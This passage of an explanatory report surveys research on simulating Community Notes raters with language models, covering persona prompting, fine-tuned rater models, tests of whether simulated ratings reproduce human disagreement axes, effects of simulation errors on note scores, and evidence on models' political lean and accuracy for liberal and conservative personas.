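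To handle an unbalanced pool of raters, jury learning gives each camp a fixed number of seats, while Supernotes draws jurors at random and removes the effect of their positions from the score. In the earlier example of 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, Note B would beat Note A under either approach. However, fixed seats require party labels, which Community Notes doesn't have.

De and colleagues also built on a 2022 paper by Michiel Bakker and others, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Bakker's team paired a model that writes consensus statements with a preference model that predicts how much each person would agree with them. The preference model uses an opinion the person has written, so it can make predictions for people who have never rated anything. The team combined these predictions using a simple social welfare function,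 a formula that turns individual approval into a group score. De and colleagues replaced that formula with the Community Notes algorithm.

### Tuning a model on what partisans write

An operator without ratings can train a model on text from each political community. In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) started with about a million US Twitter users and inferred their party from the politicians they followed. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then trained one copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each side's tweets, using about 4.76 million tweets per side.

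To measure a party's view of a person or group, Jiang and colleagues had that party's model complete a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A sentiment classifier scored each completion as negative, neutral or positive, and the average score was the party's stance. The researchers compared these stances with an April 2020 survey in which Americans rated 30 public figures and groups, to test whether the models correctly predicted which party would rate each one higher.

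The tuned models were right 97.3% of the time over five runs. GPT-3, prompted to speak as a Democrat or Republican, was right 93.3%, a difference of about one item in 30. A simple search for tweets containing the person's surname or the group's name, followed by the same sentiment scoring, also reached 93.3%. These figures come from the best version of each method. With other wordings of the phrase, accuracy fell as low as 84.7% for the tuned models and 83.3% for GPT-3.

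This test is much easier than predicting ratings for a bridging algorithm, because always answering "Democrats" would have been right 70% of the time and the size of the party gap did not matter.

*Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used the same tweets to train one model for both sides. Each training example began with an instruction to produce a liberal or conservative perspective, so an operator could switch sides by changing the instruction. The paper compared the model's output with real partisan tweets on subjects such as Covid-19 and abortion. The model captured emotions and moral language well but was less precise about stance, meaning whether a text supports or opposes something. Stance is probably the most useful of the three for predicting a rating.

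Tuning on partisan text reproduces a typical voice for each party, but not the differences in views and leniency among its members. Jiang and colleagues' selection rule also excluded everyone who followed politicians from both parties, and these people may be especially likely to approve of a note across party lines.

### Direct comparisons with persona prompting

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared persona prompting with fine-tuned models on the same raters. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the US, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. For the persona method, they prompted Llama 3 with a rater's age, gender, race and education. They also fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 to predict each rater's answer from the text alone, from the text plus those four attributes, from the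 text plus an ID number for the rater, or from all three. They trained each version 30 times on each task.

When the model was tested on new texts but with raters it had seen in training, the ID number helped most. The four attributes helped less, and adding them to the ID did not improve results substantially further. Prompting did worse than fine-tuning on most tasks. Adding the rater's profile to the prompt mostly made no difference or made predictions slightly worse, except on politeness, where it raised the accuracy measure by about three points.

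Attributes helped mostly with people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so that the profile identified them individually. Attributes brought no consistent or substantial gain for people with common profiles.

For raters who were not in the training data, adding attributes or ID numbers to the text improved predictions at most negligibly. The fine-tuned models still beat prompting, probably because they had learned how people in general use these rating scales.

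The models with IDs also came closest to the real spread of ratings on texts that divided people, which is encouraging for bridging. But the profiles did not include party, and party may predict ratings of a political note much better than education predicts ratings of a polite email. The wider evidence on IDs is also mixed, as Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fleisig and others in which demographic information helped but IDs did worse than the text alone.

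*LLM-as-a-Demographic* suggests one reason profiles in prompts help so little on average. It tested 23 open models on three of the five datasets. In models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile moved predictions closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the average.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on much less data. They used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about Covid-19. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the answers of 74 of these people and predicted the answers of the other 1,392. Every method used a detailed profile of each person, including political orientation, media use and attitudes to evidence. Some prompts also included five people from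 the training sample as examples.

The table concerns discernment, a person's average accuracy rating for true claims minus their average for false ones. The first column of results shows how well each method reproduced the correlations between discernment and 12 personal characteristics. The second is the correlation between predicted and actual discernment across individuals, and the third is the distance between the simulated and real distributions.

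| Method | Match with human correlations (1 is perfect) | Correlation across individuals | Distance between distributions (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims together | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Prompt with examples, all claims together | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Prompt with examples, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned to write out the answer | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
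| Fine-tuned with a classifier added | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The fine-tuned model with a classifier, which chooses among fixed answers much as the Supernotes network does, had the best result in every column. But in the first two columns, its uncertainty intervals overlap with those of the best prompt (0.85 against 0.80 and 0.37 against 0.31). The other fine-tuned model did worse than a good prompt on all three measures. The ranking is provisional because each result comes from a single run.

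None of the test respondents were in the training data, so training can help with new people if their profiles are detailed enough. Even so, the best method, with a correlation of 0.37, explained only about 14% of the variation in discernment between individuals.

Training on data from far more people may help models with unfamiliar questions. Choi and colleagues cite work by Kolluri and others, who trained two models on about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in social science experiments. The models' prediction errors on new experiments were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's.

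These comparisons favour training when many past ratings from the same raters are available. None of them used Community Notes ratings, so they don't show which approach would work better there.

### New raters, new topics and privacy

A model that identifies raters by ID cannot make specific predictions about someone who was absent from training, whereas persona prompting can. The Supernotes model partly avoids this problem because it identifies raters by position. Once the Community Notes algorithm has placed a newcomer on the axis, the model can use that position without retraining. However, the algorithm's penalty pulls the positions of people with few ratings toward zero, so newcomers will look like centrists at first.

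The model's performance on new topics is harder to assess. The network can process a note on any subject, but it can predict a partisan split only if the training notes contained something similar. De and colleagues split their data by date and showed that the model works on later notes, but they did not hold out whole topics, and many of the later notes probably concern familiar subjects.

Persona prompting relies on what the language model learned in training, which also goes out of date. GPT-3's training data ended in October 2019, before the pandemic, and Anthony Fauci, a leading US public health official, was one of the two items it got wrong in Jiang and colleagues' test. The models tuned on tweets up to April 2020 got him right. The Democratic model's most likely completion of "Dr. Fauci is a" was "hero", and the Republican model's was "liar". A rater-history model also needs updating,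 with both new ratings and new text.

Training on individuals' behaviour also creates a privacy risk that generic personas avoid. The Community Notes data are anonymous, and the Supernotes network uses only two numbers per rater, but models that learn more about each person could reveal more. Orlikowski and colleagues' results show that deleting ID numbers isn't enough, because a rare combination of demographic attributes can still identify someone.

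Models tuned on text can also repeat it. About 65% of the tweets from Jiang and colleagues' Republican model, and 70% of those from their Democratic model, appeared in the training data. Some of these were probably stock phrases.

### The model inherits its axis of disagreement

The main limit of the Supernotes model is that it receives each rater's position on the axis of disagreement as an input. The Community Notes algorithm has already found that axis in human ratings, so the model learns only how people at different points on it respond to different texts.

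Suppose that every rater under 50 approves a note about pensions, every rater over 50 rejects it, and each political camp has equal numbers of younger and older raters. The model cannot distinguish a younger rater from an older one with the same factor and intercept, so the best it can do is predict a 50% chance of approval for everyone. The simulated ratings would therefore vary randomly instead of splitting by age as the real ratings do.

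This may matter little for a single note, because the live algorithm has only one axis and would also treat most of the age split as noise. But if age began to divide raters on many notes, the algorithm could detect that in new human ratings and shift its axis. Simulated ratings would still follow the old axis, so a platform that relied on them would keep rewarding agreement between left and right after age had become the more important divide.

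Jury learning is less restricted because it learns 32 numbers for each rater directly from the ratings and can represent several kinds of disagreement at once. It would still need new human ratings to represent a divide absent from its training data.

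## Whether simulated ratings reproduce who disagrees with whom

Bridging scores depend on who agrees with whom, so the most direct test of simulated raters is to run the Community Notes algorithm on their ratings and check whether the results match those from human ratings.

### Fitting the model twice

Researchers take notes that many people have rated and have a simulated rater stand in for each person, rating the same notes that person rated. They then fit the rating model separately to the human and simulated ratings and compare three results for every note. The note factors show whether simulated raters split over the same notes as people, and in the same direction. The note intercepts show whether each note gets the right bridging score, and the final statuses show whether X would publish the same notes.

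The simulated raters have to rate exactly the notes that their human counterparts rated, because people choose what to rate and those choices affect the fit. Researchers also need to measure how closely two groups of people would match, which they can do by randomly splitting the human raters in half, fitting the model to each half and comparing the results. No simulation can be expected to match people better than the halves match each other.

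Community Notes doesn't record raters' party, so partisan personas have no obvious human counterparts in its data. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study of AI-written notes, sorted real raters by their factors into left (below −0.15), neutral (−0.15 to 0.15) and right (above 0.15). A tester could pair Democratic personas with the left group and Republican personas with the right, although neither label suits the neutral group.

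X publishes its scoring code, so researchers can calculate statuses themselves. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and matched 99.7% of the statuses on the site. But a status depends on more than the intercept. According to the dataset paper *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), the system also drops raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five, refines the scores using raters' tags, and reconciles the results of several scorers. A full comparison of statuses would therefore need simulated tags as well as simulated ratings.

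### Lining up the two fits

The sign of the factor axis is arbitrary, so factors from two separate fits are not directly comparable. Suppose three notes have factors of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 in the human fit and 0.4, 0 and −0.4 in the simulated one. Their correlation is −1, but both fits may describe the same disagreement. To compare them, the researcher has to flip the sign of every rater and note factor in one fit. Choosing the sign that gives the better match would make even a useless simulation look slightly good, so the researcher should choose the sign on one set of notes and measure the match on another.

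With two factors per rater and note, the axes can also rotate. Rotating them by 45 degrees changes a note's coordinates from (0.4, 0) to about (0.28, 0.28), but no predicted rating changes if the raters' coordinates rotate too. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) fitted a two-factor version of the model to X's public ratings and fixed the rotation by choosing as its first axis the one along which notes vary most. That rule is less reliable for comparing two fits, because small differences in the data can mix the axes when they are about equally strong. When the paper refitted the model to a subset of topics, the new first axis correlated 0.63 with the original first axis, but the new second axis correlated only 0.26 (ignoring sign) with each of the original two. It is safer to rotate the simulated fit to match the human one as closely as possible, again measuring the match on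 separate notes.

The zero point of the factor scale can also shift, which affects the bridging score. Adding 0.2 to every rater factor leaves every prediction unchanged if each note's intercept falls by 0.2 times its factor. The intercept of a note with a factor of −0.4 would then rise by 0.08, which could take it from 0.35 to 0.43, past the threshold for Helpful status. Only the penalties determine where zero falls, so a simulated panel with a different political balance could give divisive notes different scores even if every individual rating were right.

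De and colleagues avoided these problems when they placed 42 survey participants on the Community Notes axis. Each participant rated ten existing notes on US politics that had large note factors. The researchers then used these ratings to estimate each participant's position, keeping the model's parameters fixed. Personas could rate the same kind of notes. But this method starts from the human axis, so it cannot show whether simulated ratings would produce that axis on their own.

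### Why accurate ratings are not enough

A simulation can predict single ratings fairly well without reproducing any disagreement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59.6% of ratings in X's public data are helpful, 37.4% not helpful and 3.0% somewhat helpful. Guessing the average every time would give a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 0.48. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a model with only intercepts, which represent how lenient each rater is and how popular each note is, had an error of 0.377 on ratings it had not seen. Adding one factor reduced that to 0.309. The intercept-only model, which has no axis of disagreement between raters, therefore achieved about 60% of the improvement over guessing the average.

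Simulated raters can also share errors. If a hundred raters are each off by 0.3 in random directions, the error in their average is only about 0.03. If the ratings from one of two equal-sized camps are always 0.1 too low, the individual errors are smaller, but they don't cancel. With the camps at −1 and +1, the note's intercept and factor would each be off by 0.05.

A simulation could correctly predict which notes are published and which are rejected while misrepresenting who disagreed with whom. In an earlier one-factor fit by Andreou and Sirivianos, the estimated intercepts separated published notes from rejected ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.993), while the factor alone did no better than chance. The intercepts were less accurate at separating published notes from all other notes (AUC 0.880), most of which were still waiting for ratings, so errors in the intercept probably matter most for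 that distinction.

Among human raters, the pattern of disagreement can change while note scores stay much the same. Bertani and colleagues compared rater and note factors before and after the bridging algorithm replaced the old approval rule. Both sets of factors became less sharply divided into two camps, but the distribution of note intercepts did not change significantly.

They also measured disagreement without using the factors, by building a network of positive and negative interactions from contributors' ratings of one another's notes. Contributors disagreed more often (the share of negative interactions rose from 0.320 to 0.390) but split less cleanly into two opposing groups (a measure of this split fell from 0.740 to 0.649). The study can't establish that the algorithm caused these changes, since the contributor population and the platform changed at the same time. Still, both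 measures would be useful for checking simulated ratings because they don't require aligning axes.

### What researchers have tested so far

No one appears to have published this test with persona-prompted raters on Community Notes data. The nearest evidence comes from De and colleagues' rater-history model, whose simulated note intercepts were off by 0.09 on average. They took rater positions from the human fit and did not compare note factors or statuses, so their results cover only one of the three comparisons.

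The survey by De and colleagues provides a check on the simulated scores. They included a Supernote only if its simulated score was above 0.40 and higher than that of the best existing note. When they ran the algorithm on the survey participants' ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the best existing notes 0.24. The simulated scores ranked the two groups correctly but were too high for the Supernotes. Part of this gap may come from the survey itself, because each note had only about five ratings and the penalty pulls scores toward zero when there are few ratings. The participants were also paid members of the public, not Community Notes contributors.

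The evidence on persona-prompted raters comes mainly from opinion surveys. Bang and colleagues found that the personas' answers were too correlated across issues, and Suchecki and Florès found that they varied along too few independent dimensions. If personas rate notes the same way, the algorithm would overestimate the strength of the main axis of disagreement and miss some of the weaker ones. That is a reasonable expectation, but nobody seems to have tested it on notes.

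Models may also differ from people in leniency. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used human ratings of hate speech to calibrate a scale of severity, then placed nine language models on it. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. Because the Community Notes algorithm subtracts each rater's leniency, it could largely correct for a constant tendency like this, but not for a model that was harsh only on notes favouring one side.

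### A second axis of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether human raters disagree along only the one axis that the live system uses. They fitted their two-factor model to 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right because it most strongly separates notes about immigration, elections and climate, while notes about scams sit near its middle. Notes about Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest from zero on the second axis, and notes about immigration lie close to zero. They interpret this axis as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They had no direct measure of anyone's trust, and they acknowledge that part of the axis may reflect region or language.

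There is stronger evidence that the second axis exists than that its name is right. The researchers hid 2% of ratings, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. Adding a second factor reduced the typical error from 0.309 to 0.290, an improvement about a quarter as large as the first factor's. A third reduced it by only 0.0008. They ran this comparison on a later public release with 55.7 million ratings, because X had replaced the original data. On the original ratings, they had tested at most two factors, and the second reduced the error from 0.294 to 0.278.

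They also shuffled the ratings at random, which destroyed any real pattern of disagreement. The second factor then no longer helped predict hidden ratings, but the two axes still split the variation among notes almost equally. A second axis that explains a lot of variation may therefore be only noise, and noisy simulated raters could produce one. Anyone comparing simulated and human ratings should check whether the second factor predicts hidden ratings in both.

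Goyal and colleagues argue against adding factors, partly because a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US congressional votes. That comparison is weak because, as Andreou and Sirivianos note, strongly polarised parties can make votes look one-dimensional even when legislators disagree on several underlying issues. Goyal and colleagues also warn that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so extra factors may fit noise and make note scores less reliable. The prediction test addresses much of this concern, since a factor that fitted only noise would not improve predictions of hidden ratings.

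Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether the second axis merely records a note's topic. They estimated rater positions without the notes they had classified as about Covid-19 or Ukraine. They then fixed those positions, used half of the ratings on each excluded topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half. The second axis reduced the error by 0.064 for Covid-19 and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis did on either topic. Shuffling the second-axis positions among raters removed the improvement. Raters therefore differ in some way that carries over between topics, although the test doesn't show that this difference is trust in institutions.

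### Notes that cross party lines but split on trust

The second axis is closely related to which notes X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos took notes with at least 100 ratings, kept the fifth that divided left and right least, and grouped those by how strongly they divided raters on the second axis. X published 71.5% of the notes in the least divisive group and 11.7% in the most divisive.

The minimum number of ratings affects this comparison. Without a minimum, the published share fell from 45.8% to 2.7%, partly because notes that split on the second axis received about half as many ratings, an average of 58 compared with 118.

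X's current rule would not publish these notes under either the one-factor or the two-factor fit, because the note intercept falls by a similar amount in both. Some of the notes may be less helpful. But the one-factor fit does not show why a note scores low. In that fit, the note appears to hardly divide people and to have below-average appeal, while the two-factor fit shows that raters at one end of the second axis support it.

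A simulated panel defined only by party cannot reproduce this second disagreement. Suppose each party has equal numbers of people who trust institutions and people who don't, and 90% of the trusting group and 40% of the distrusting group approve a note about vaccines. Approval is then 65% in both parties. A panel of party personas could match both averages exactly, but the variation within each party would be random. If trusting raters are coded as +1 and distrusting raters as −1, the note's second factor would be 0.25 in the human ratings but near zero in the simulated ones.

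In that example, the simulated panel still gets the bridging score right, but it may not if personas give the typical answer for their party instead of the average one. If 60% of each party trusted institutions, true approval would be 70%. Personas that always answered like the trusting majority would put approval at 90%, and both simulated parties would seem to support the note strongly.

Operators could add trust in institutions to each persona, but they would need to know how common it is within each party, and trust might be the wrong trait. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions on the first axis form two clusters, but positions on the second are continuous, so a panel would also need personas at many points between trust and distrust rather than two fixed types.

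### How an exaggerated party gap changes a score

Even on the left-right axis, the effect of a simulation error depends on which camp's ratings it affects. If 80% of Camp 1 and 60% of Camp 2 approve a note, and simulated raters make the gap between the camps 1.84 times as wide, the gap grows from 20 to 36.8 percentage points. The factor of 1.84 is the largest exaggeration that Bang and colleagues found for Qwen on opinion surveys. It is only an illustration here, because the error on notes could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

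The table shows three ways of producing the same gap. The last column assumes that Camp 1 has 80 raters and Camp 2 has 20.

| | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Midpoint | Pooled approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gap widened evenly | 0.884 | 0.516 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Error only in Camp 2 | 0.80 | 0.432 | 0.616 | 0.73 |
| Error only in Camp 1 | 0.968 | 0.60 | 0.784 | 0.89 |

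This example again uses the midpoint in place of the bridging score, with a global intercept of 0.30. People's ratings give the note a score of 0.40, just enough for Helpful status. Widening the gap between the camps evenly doesn't change the score. If all the error is in Camp 2, the score falls to 0.316 and the note doesn't appear on the site, but if it is all in Camp 1, the score rises to 0.484.

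A rule that requires at least 55% approval in each camp would wrongly reject the note when the gap widens evenly, because approval in Camp 2 falls to 51.6%, but an error confined to Camp 1 would not cause a wrong decision. Pooled approval and the note factor change in all three cases. With the camps at −1 and +1, the factor nearly doubles from 0.10 to 0.184. Its size matters because X generally requires a published note's factor to be below 0.5 in absolute value.

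Errors that multiply the gap between camps also favour notes that both camps approve equally. If 65% of each camp approves a second note, there is no gap to widen, so its midpoint stays at 0.65. That is below the first note's midpoint of 0.70 in people's ratings, but if the error is in Camp 2, the first note falls to 0.616 and the second ranks higher. A system that used these scores to choose between drafts would tend to pick the less divisive one even when the other had more support across both camps.

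For very popular notes, the gap between the camps cannot widen equally in both directions, because approval cannot exceed 100%. If the camps approve a note at rates of 0.95 and 0.75, widening the gap evenly to 0.368 would put Camp 1 at 1.034. If Camp 1 stops at 1 and the gap is still 0.368, Camp 2 falls to 0.632 and the midpoint drops from 0.85 to 0.816. Exaggerating the party gap can therefore lower the scores of notes with the broadest support, even when the model has no bias toward either side.

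### How rater errors affect a note's status

Truong and colleagues studied how rater behaviour affects publication by generating artificial ratings for notes whose true helpfulness they had set. The ratings came from a formula with randomly drawn leniency and political positions, not from a language model. The researchers then ran X's algorithm on the ratings and counted how often it reached the right decision.

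When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The main simulations were closer to the real system, with 10,750 raters giving about 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes, so most raters never saw most notes. In these simulations, the algorithm generally failed to publish over 40% of helpful notes even though every rater was honest. The paper reports 30–40% for the most favourable settings.

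Missing ratings presumably explain much of that difference, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways. Simulated raters have an advantage here because they can rate every note, but filling in the missing ratings helps only if their errors aren't all in the same direction.

The results also depended heavily on the characteristics of the raters and notes. When raters varied widely in leniency, over 80% of helpful notes went unpublished. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful. Both kinds of error increased when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side and decreased when they preferred notes from the other side. Making raters more polarised reduced the share of published notes that were unhelpful, so exaggerated partisanship among raters doesn't always make the algorithm publish worse notes.

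In the basic setting, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published, which suggests that most wrongly published notes were close to the threshold.

Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately rejected helpful notes from one side. Once these bad-faith raters made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the notes they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If raters were polarised or tended to choose notes by side, as few as 5% bad-faith raters could be enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

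Simulated raters could have a similar effect without any intent to manipulate. If one language model simulates every Republican rater and wrongly rejects a certain kind of note, all of the simulated Republicans share the error. The study's percentages don't apply directly to simulated raters, because its hostile raters swapped their chances of answering "helpful" and "not helpful" on every targeted note. A model's errors would probably be milder.

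X's filter for unreliable raters might not catch such errors. It compares raters' ratings with the algorithm's own verdicts, so it stops working when bad ratings are common enough to change those verdicts. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, this happened when about 12% of raters consistently rejected helpful notes from both sides.

### Why a rater with few ratings looks neutral

The algorithm can subtract a rater's partisan approval only if it has an accurate estimate of the rater's position, and the penalty on factors keeps newcomers' estimates near zero. Goyal and colleagues describe this as a strength and a weakness. Without the penalty, positions estimated from a few ratings would be mostly noise, but with it, the algorithm treats a committed partisan who has just joined as neutral.

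How quickly the estimate improves depends on which notes the person rates. With everything else held fixed, the model's estimate of a rater's factor is

f_u = Σ(f_n × e) / (Σf_n² + 0.03)

where e is what remains of each rating after subtracting the intercepts, and 0.03 is the penalty. Suppose a rater's true position is −1 and the ratings contain no random variation. After two notes with factors of 0.1, the estimate is −0.02 / 0.05, or −0.4. After ten such notes it is −0.77. Two notes with factors of 0.4 would already bring it to −0.91, because people's ratings of divisive notes reveal much more about their politics.

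Suppose this rater, still placed at −0.4, approves a note with a factor of −0.4. The rater's politics account for 0.4 of the rating, but the algorithm subtracts only 0.16 (−0.4 × −0.4). It treats the other 0.24 as evidence that the note is helpful. Raters near zero also directly influence the score, because changing the note factor does little to explain their approval.

X's minimum of ten ratings per rater limits this problem, but an operator could easily recreate it by inventing new personas for each note. Each persona would have only one rating, so the algorithm would exclude them all. If the operator removed the minimum, the algorithm would place the personas near zero and count most of their partisan approval as helpfulness.

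Inconsistent personas would cause a milder version of the same problem. If a persona answers at random half the time, its ratings follow the note factors only half as closely, so the algorithm places it about halfway between its intended position and the centre. Every persona could first rate a common set of divisive notes, as De and colleagues' participants did. This would give the algorithm enough ratings to place each persona, but would not make an inconsistent one answer more reliably.

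## Unequal accuracy for liberal and conservative raters

Critics often say that language models simulate conservatives less accurately than liberals. Such a difference would matter for a note's bridging score, because an error in only one camp's simulated ratings changes the score, while an error spread evenly over both camps largely cancels out.

That criticism combines three claims: that a model's own answers lean left, that it simulates conservatives less accurately than liberals, and that it caricatures conservatives more than liberals. The evidence for the lean is strong, but the evidence for the difference in accuracy is thin. The little evidence that compares caricature of the two sides suggests that models exaggerate Democrats more.

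### Lean, accuracy and caricature

Researchers measure a model's political lean by asking it political questions without assigning it a party and placing its answers on the same scale as real voters' answers. They measure its accuracy by having it play each side and comparing its answers with those of real people on that side. To test for caricature, they also need to know the direction of the error. Simulated partisans are caricatures if their answers are further from the other party's, or more alike, than real partisans' answers are.

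Suppose real Democrats average 3 and real Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale, where 7 is the most conservative answer. A model that answers 3 without a persona leans left. If it also answers 3 as a Democrat and 6 as a Republican, it is less accurate for Republicans because it exaggerates their conservatism. If it answers 4 as a Republican, the error is just as large, but the simulated Republican is too moderate. If it answers 5 as a Republican, it matches both parties' averages despite its own lean.

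### The lean in models' own answers

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with US politicians, judges and voters. For the comparison with voters, they used 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 people. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter, without naming a party, and placed all the answers on a single left-right scale. Strong Democrats in the survey averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

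Every model placed on the scale fell on the Democratic side. The most conservative ones, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Removing the role-play instruction changed few answers, so the role-play probably did not cause the lean.

The lean varies a lot by issue. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on health care, government spending, climate and welfare, but between the two parties on guns, immigration and taxes. Overall, about half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The lean also depends on the comparison group, as the same models looked fairly moderate next to members of Congress on the main partisan dimension.

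A model's political lean can also affect a simulation through the personas. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers drew 1,000 people per state from census data on age, sex, race and state. Language models then added facts such as income and occupation, then political affiliation and leisure interests, and finally a free-form life story. The simulated people voted in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

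Personas with only the census data came closest to the real results. The more of each persona the model wrote, the further left the votes moved, and with free-form life stories the Democrat won every state in the 2024 simulation. Li, Chen and colleagues found the same leftward shift when one model wrote the personas and another simulated their votes. The personas' preferences also shifted toward environmentally friendly cars and humanities degrees.

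This problem comes mainly from the makeup of the simulated population. The census personas weren't assigned a party, so the study doesn't show how well a model imitates a Republican. An operator could keep the right number of Republicans by assigning each persona a party, but a life story written by the model might still make those personas more liberal than real Republicans.

### Accuracy when a model plays each side

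In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) tested open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. He told each model that it was politically and ethically liberal, moderate or conservative, then gave it a questionnaire on moral values 50 times. He compared the answers with published averages for people who described themselves the same way.

The mean squared error was 0.665 for liberals and 0.972 for conservatives. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.82 and 0.99 points on a scale from 0 to 5, so the models were somewhat worse at simulating conservatives. Squared errors have no sign, so these figures don't show whether the simulated conservatives were too liberal or too extreme.

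Münker also measured how much a persona's answers varied between repeated runs. The average variance was 0.237 for conservatives and 0.184 for liberals, but one model, Mistral 7B, accounts for that difference. Without it, liberal personas varied slightly more than conservative ones. Moderate personas varied most, perhaps because "moderate" is a vague description.

In a June 2026 study, Choi and colleagues trained a model on 74 South Koreans' judgments of Covid-19 claims and used it to predict the judgments of 1,392 others. The model's agreement with human data was 0.85 overall and 0.40 among conservatives. These figures don't measure how often the model predicted people's answers correctly.

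The study calculated how strongly discernment, the gap between a person's accuracy ratings for true and false claims, correlated with 12 characteristics, such as age, education and trust in intuition, once for the real people and once for the simulated ones. The figures of 0.85 and 0.40 compare those two lists of correlations, using a measure called the concordance correlation coefficient:

concordance = 2 × Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

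Here x is the list of human correlations and y is the list of simulated ones. Concordance equals 1 only if every simulated correlation equals the human one. If each simulated correlation were twice the human one, and both lists averaged zero, an ordinary correlation between the lists would still be 1, but concordance would be 0.8.

The table gives the results for each political group. Higher values are better in the two middle columns, and lower values are better in the last two.

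| Group | People | Concordance (95% interval) | Correlation across individuals | Average error in discernment | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 215 | 0.40 (0.00–0.65) | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Independent | 812 | 0.86 (0.74–0.91) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Liberal | 365 | 0.73 (0.46–0.85) | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 (0.76–0.89) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

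Choi and colleagues call the gaps between groups only suggestive because the small groups have wide uncertainty intervals. The intervals for conservatives and liberals overlap between 0.46 and 0.65. These intervals also leave out some uncertainty, because the researchers trained the model once, on one sample of 74 people. If that sample had the same political mix as everyone else, it included only about 11 conservatives and 19 liberals.

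The relevant left-right comparison is between 0.40 and 0.73, since 0.85 is the overall figure. Liberals did slightly worse than conservatives on the last two measures in the table. Because the respondents were South Korean, the result is weak evidence of how well a model would simulate US Republicans.

### Evidence of no gap, or of the opposite one

The best evidence that models exaggerate Democrats' positions more than Republicans' comes from *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), by Jeoung, Ge and colleagues. They asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten political questions, most with seven-point scales, and compared the results with where each party's supporters had placed themselves.

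The measure of exaggeration divides the model's error by how distinctive the most Republican answers are. If Republicans choose those answers three times as often as Democrats, the divisor is 3 − 1 = 2. A model then scores 0.5 if it places the Republican Party one point too far right or the Democratic Party one point too far left.

All six models had a higher average exaggeration score for Democrats than for Republicans. GPT-4 scored 3.37 for Democrats and −0.08 for Republicans, while Qwen2.5 scored 0.99 and 0.75. On a questionnaire about moral values, five of the six models again exaggerated Democrats more than Republicans.

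However, these averages are unstable. GPT-4's score for Democrats had a standard deviation of 6.60 across questions, almost twice the average. The divisor is close to zero when the parties give similar answers, so a few such questions can dominate the average. The models also placed the parties rather than answering as their supporters, and a party may actually be further from the centre than its voters.

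Other studies found inaccuracies in simulations of both parties. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used chatbots to represent Democrats and Republicans on environmental questions, and both chatbots expressed more extreme views than the partisans they represented.

*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared the political contacts that models invented for survey respondents with those the respondents reported. Two Llama models and the larger Qwen2.5 model gave Republican voters too many Republican contacts, while Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen2.5 gave them too few. All the models gave too few Democratic contacts to Hispanic respondents and to people with at least a bachelor's degree. If errors in ratings vary as much between models, an operator cannot assume that a correction for one model will work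 for another.

Researchers sometimes measure how much a political label changes a model's answers, which can be confused with accuracy. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) gave 200,000 personas a 62-statement political test, then repeated it with "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" added to each persona's description.

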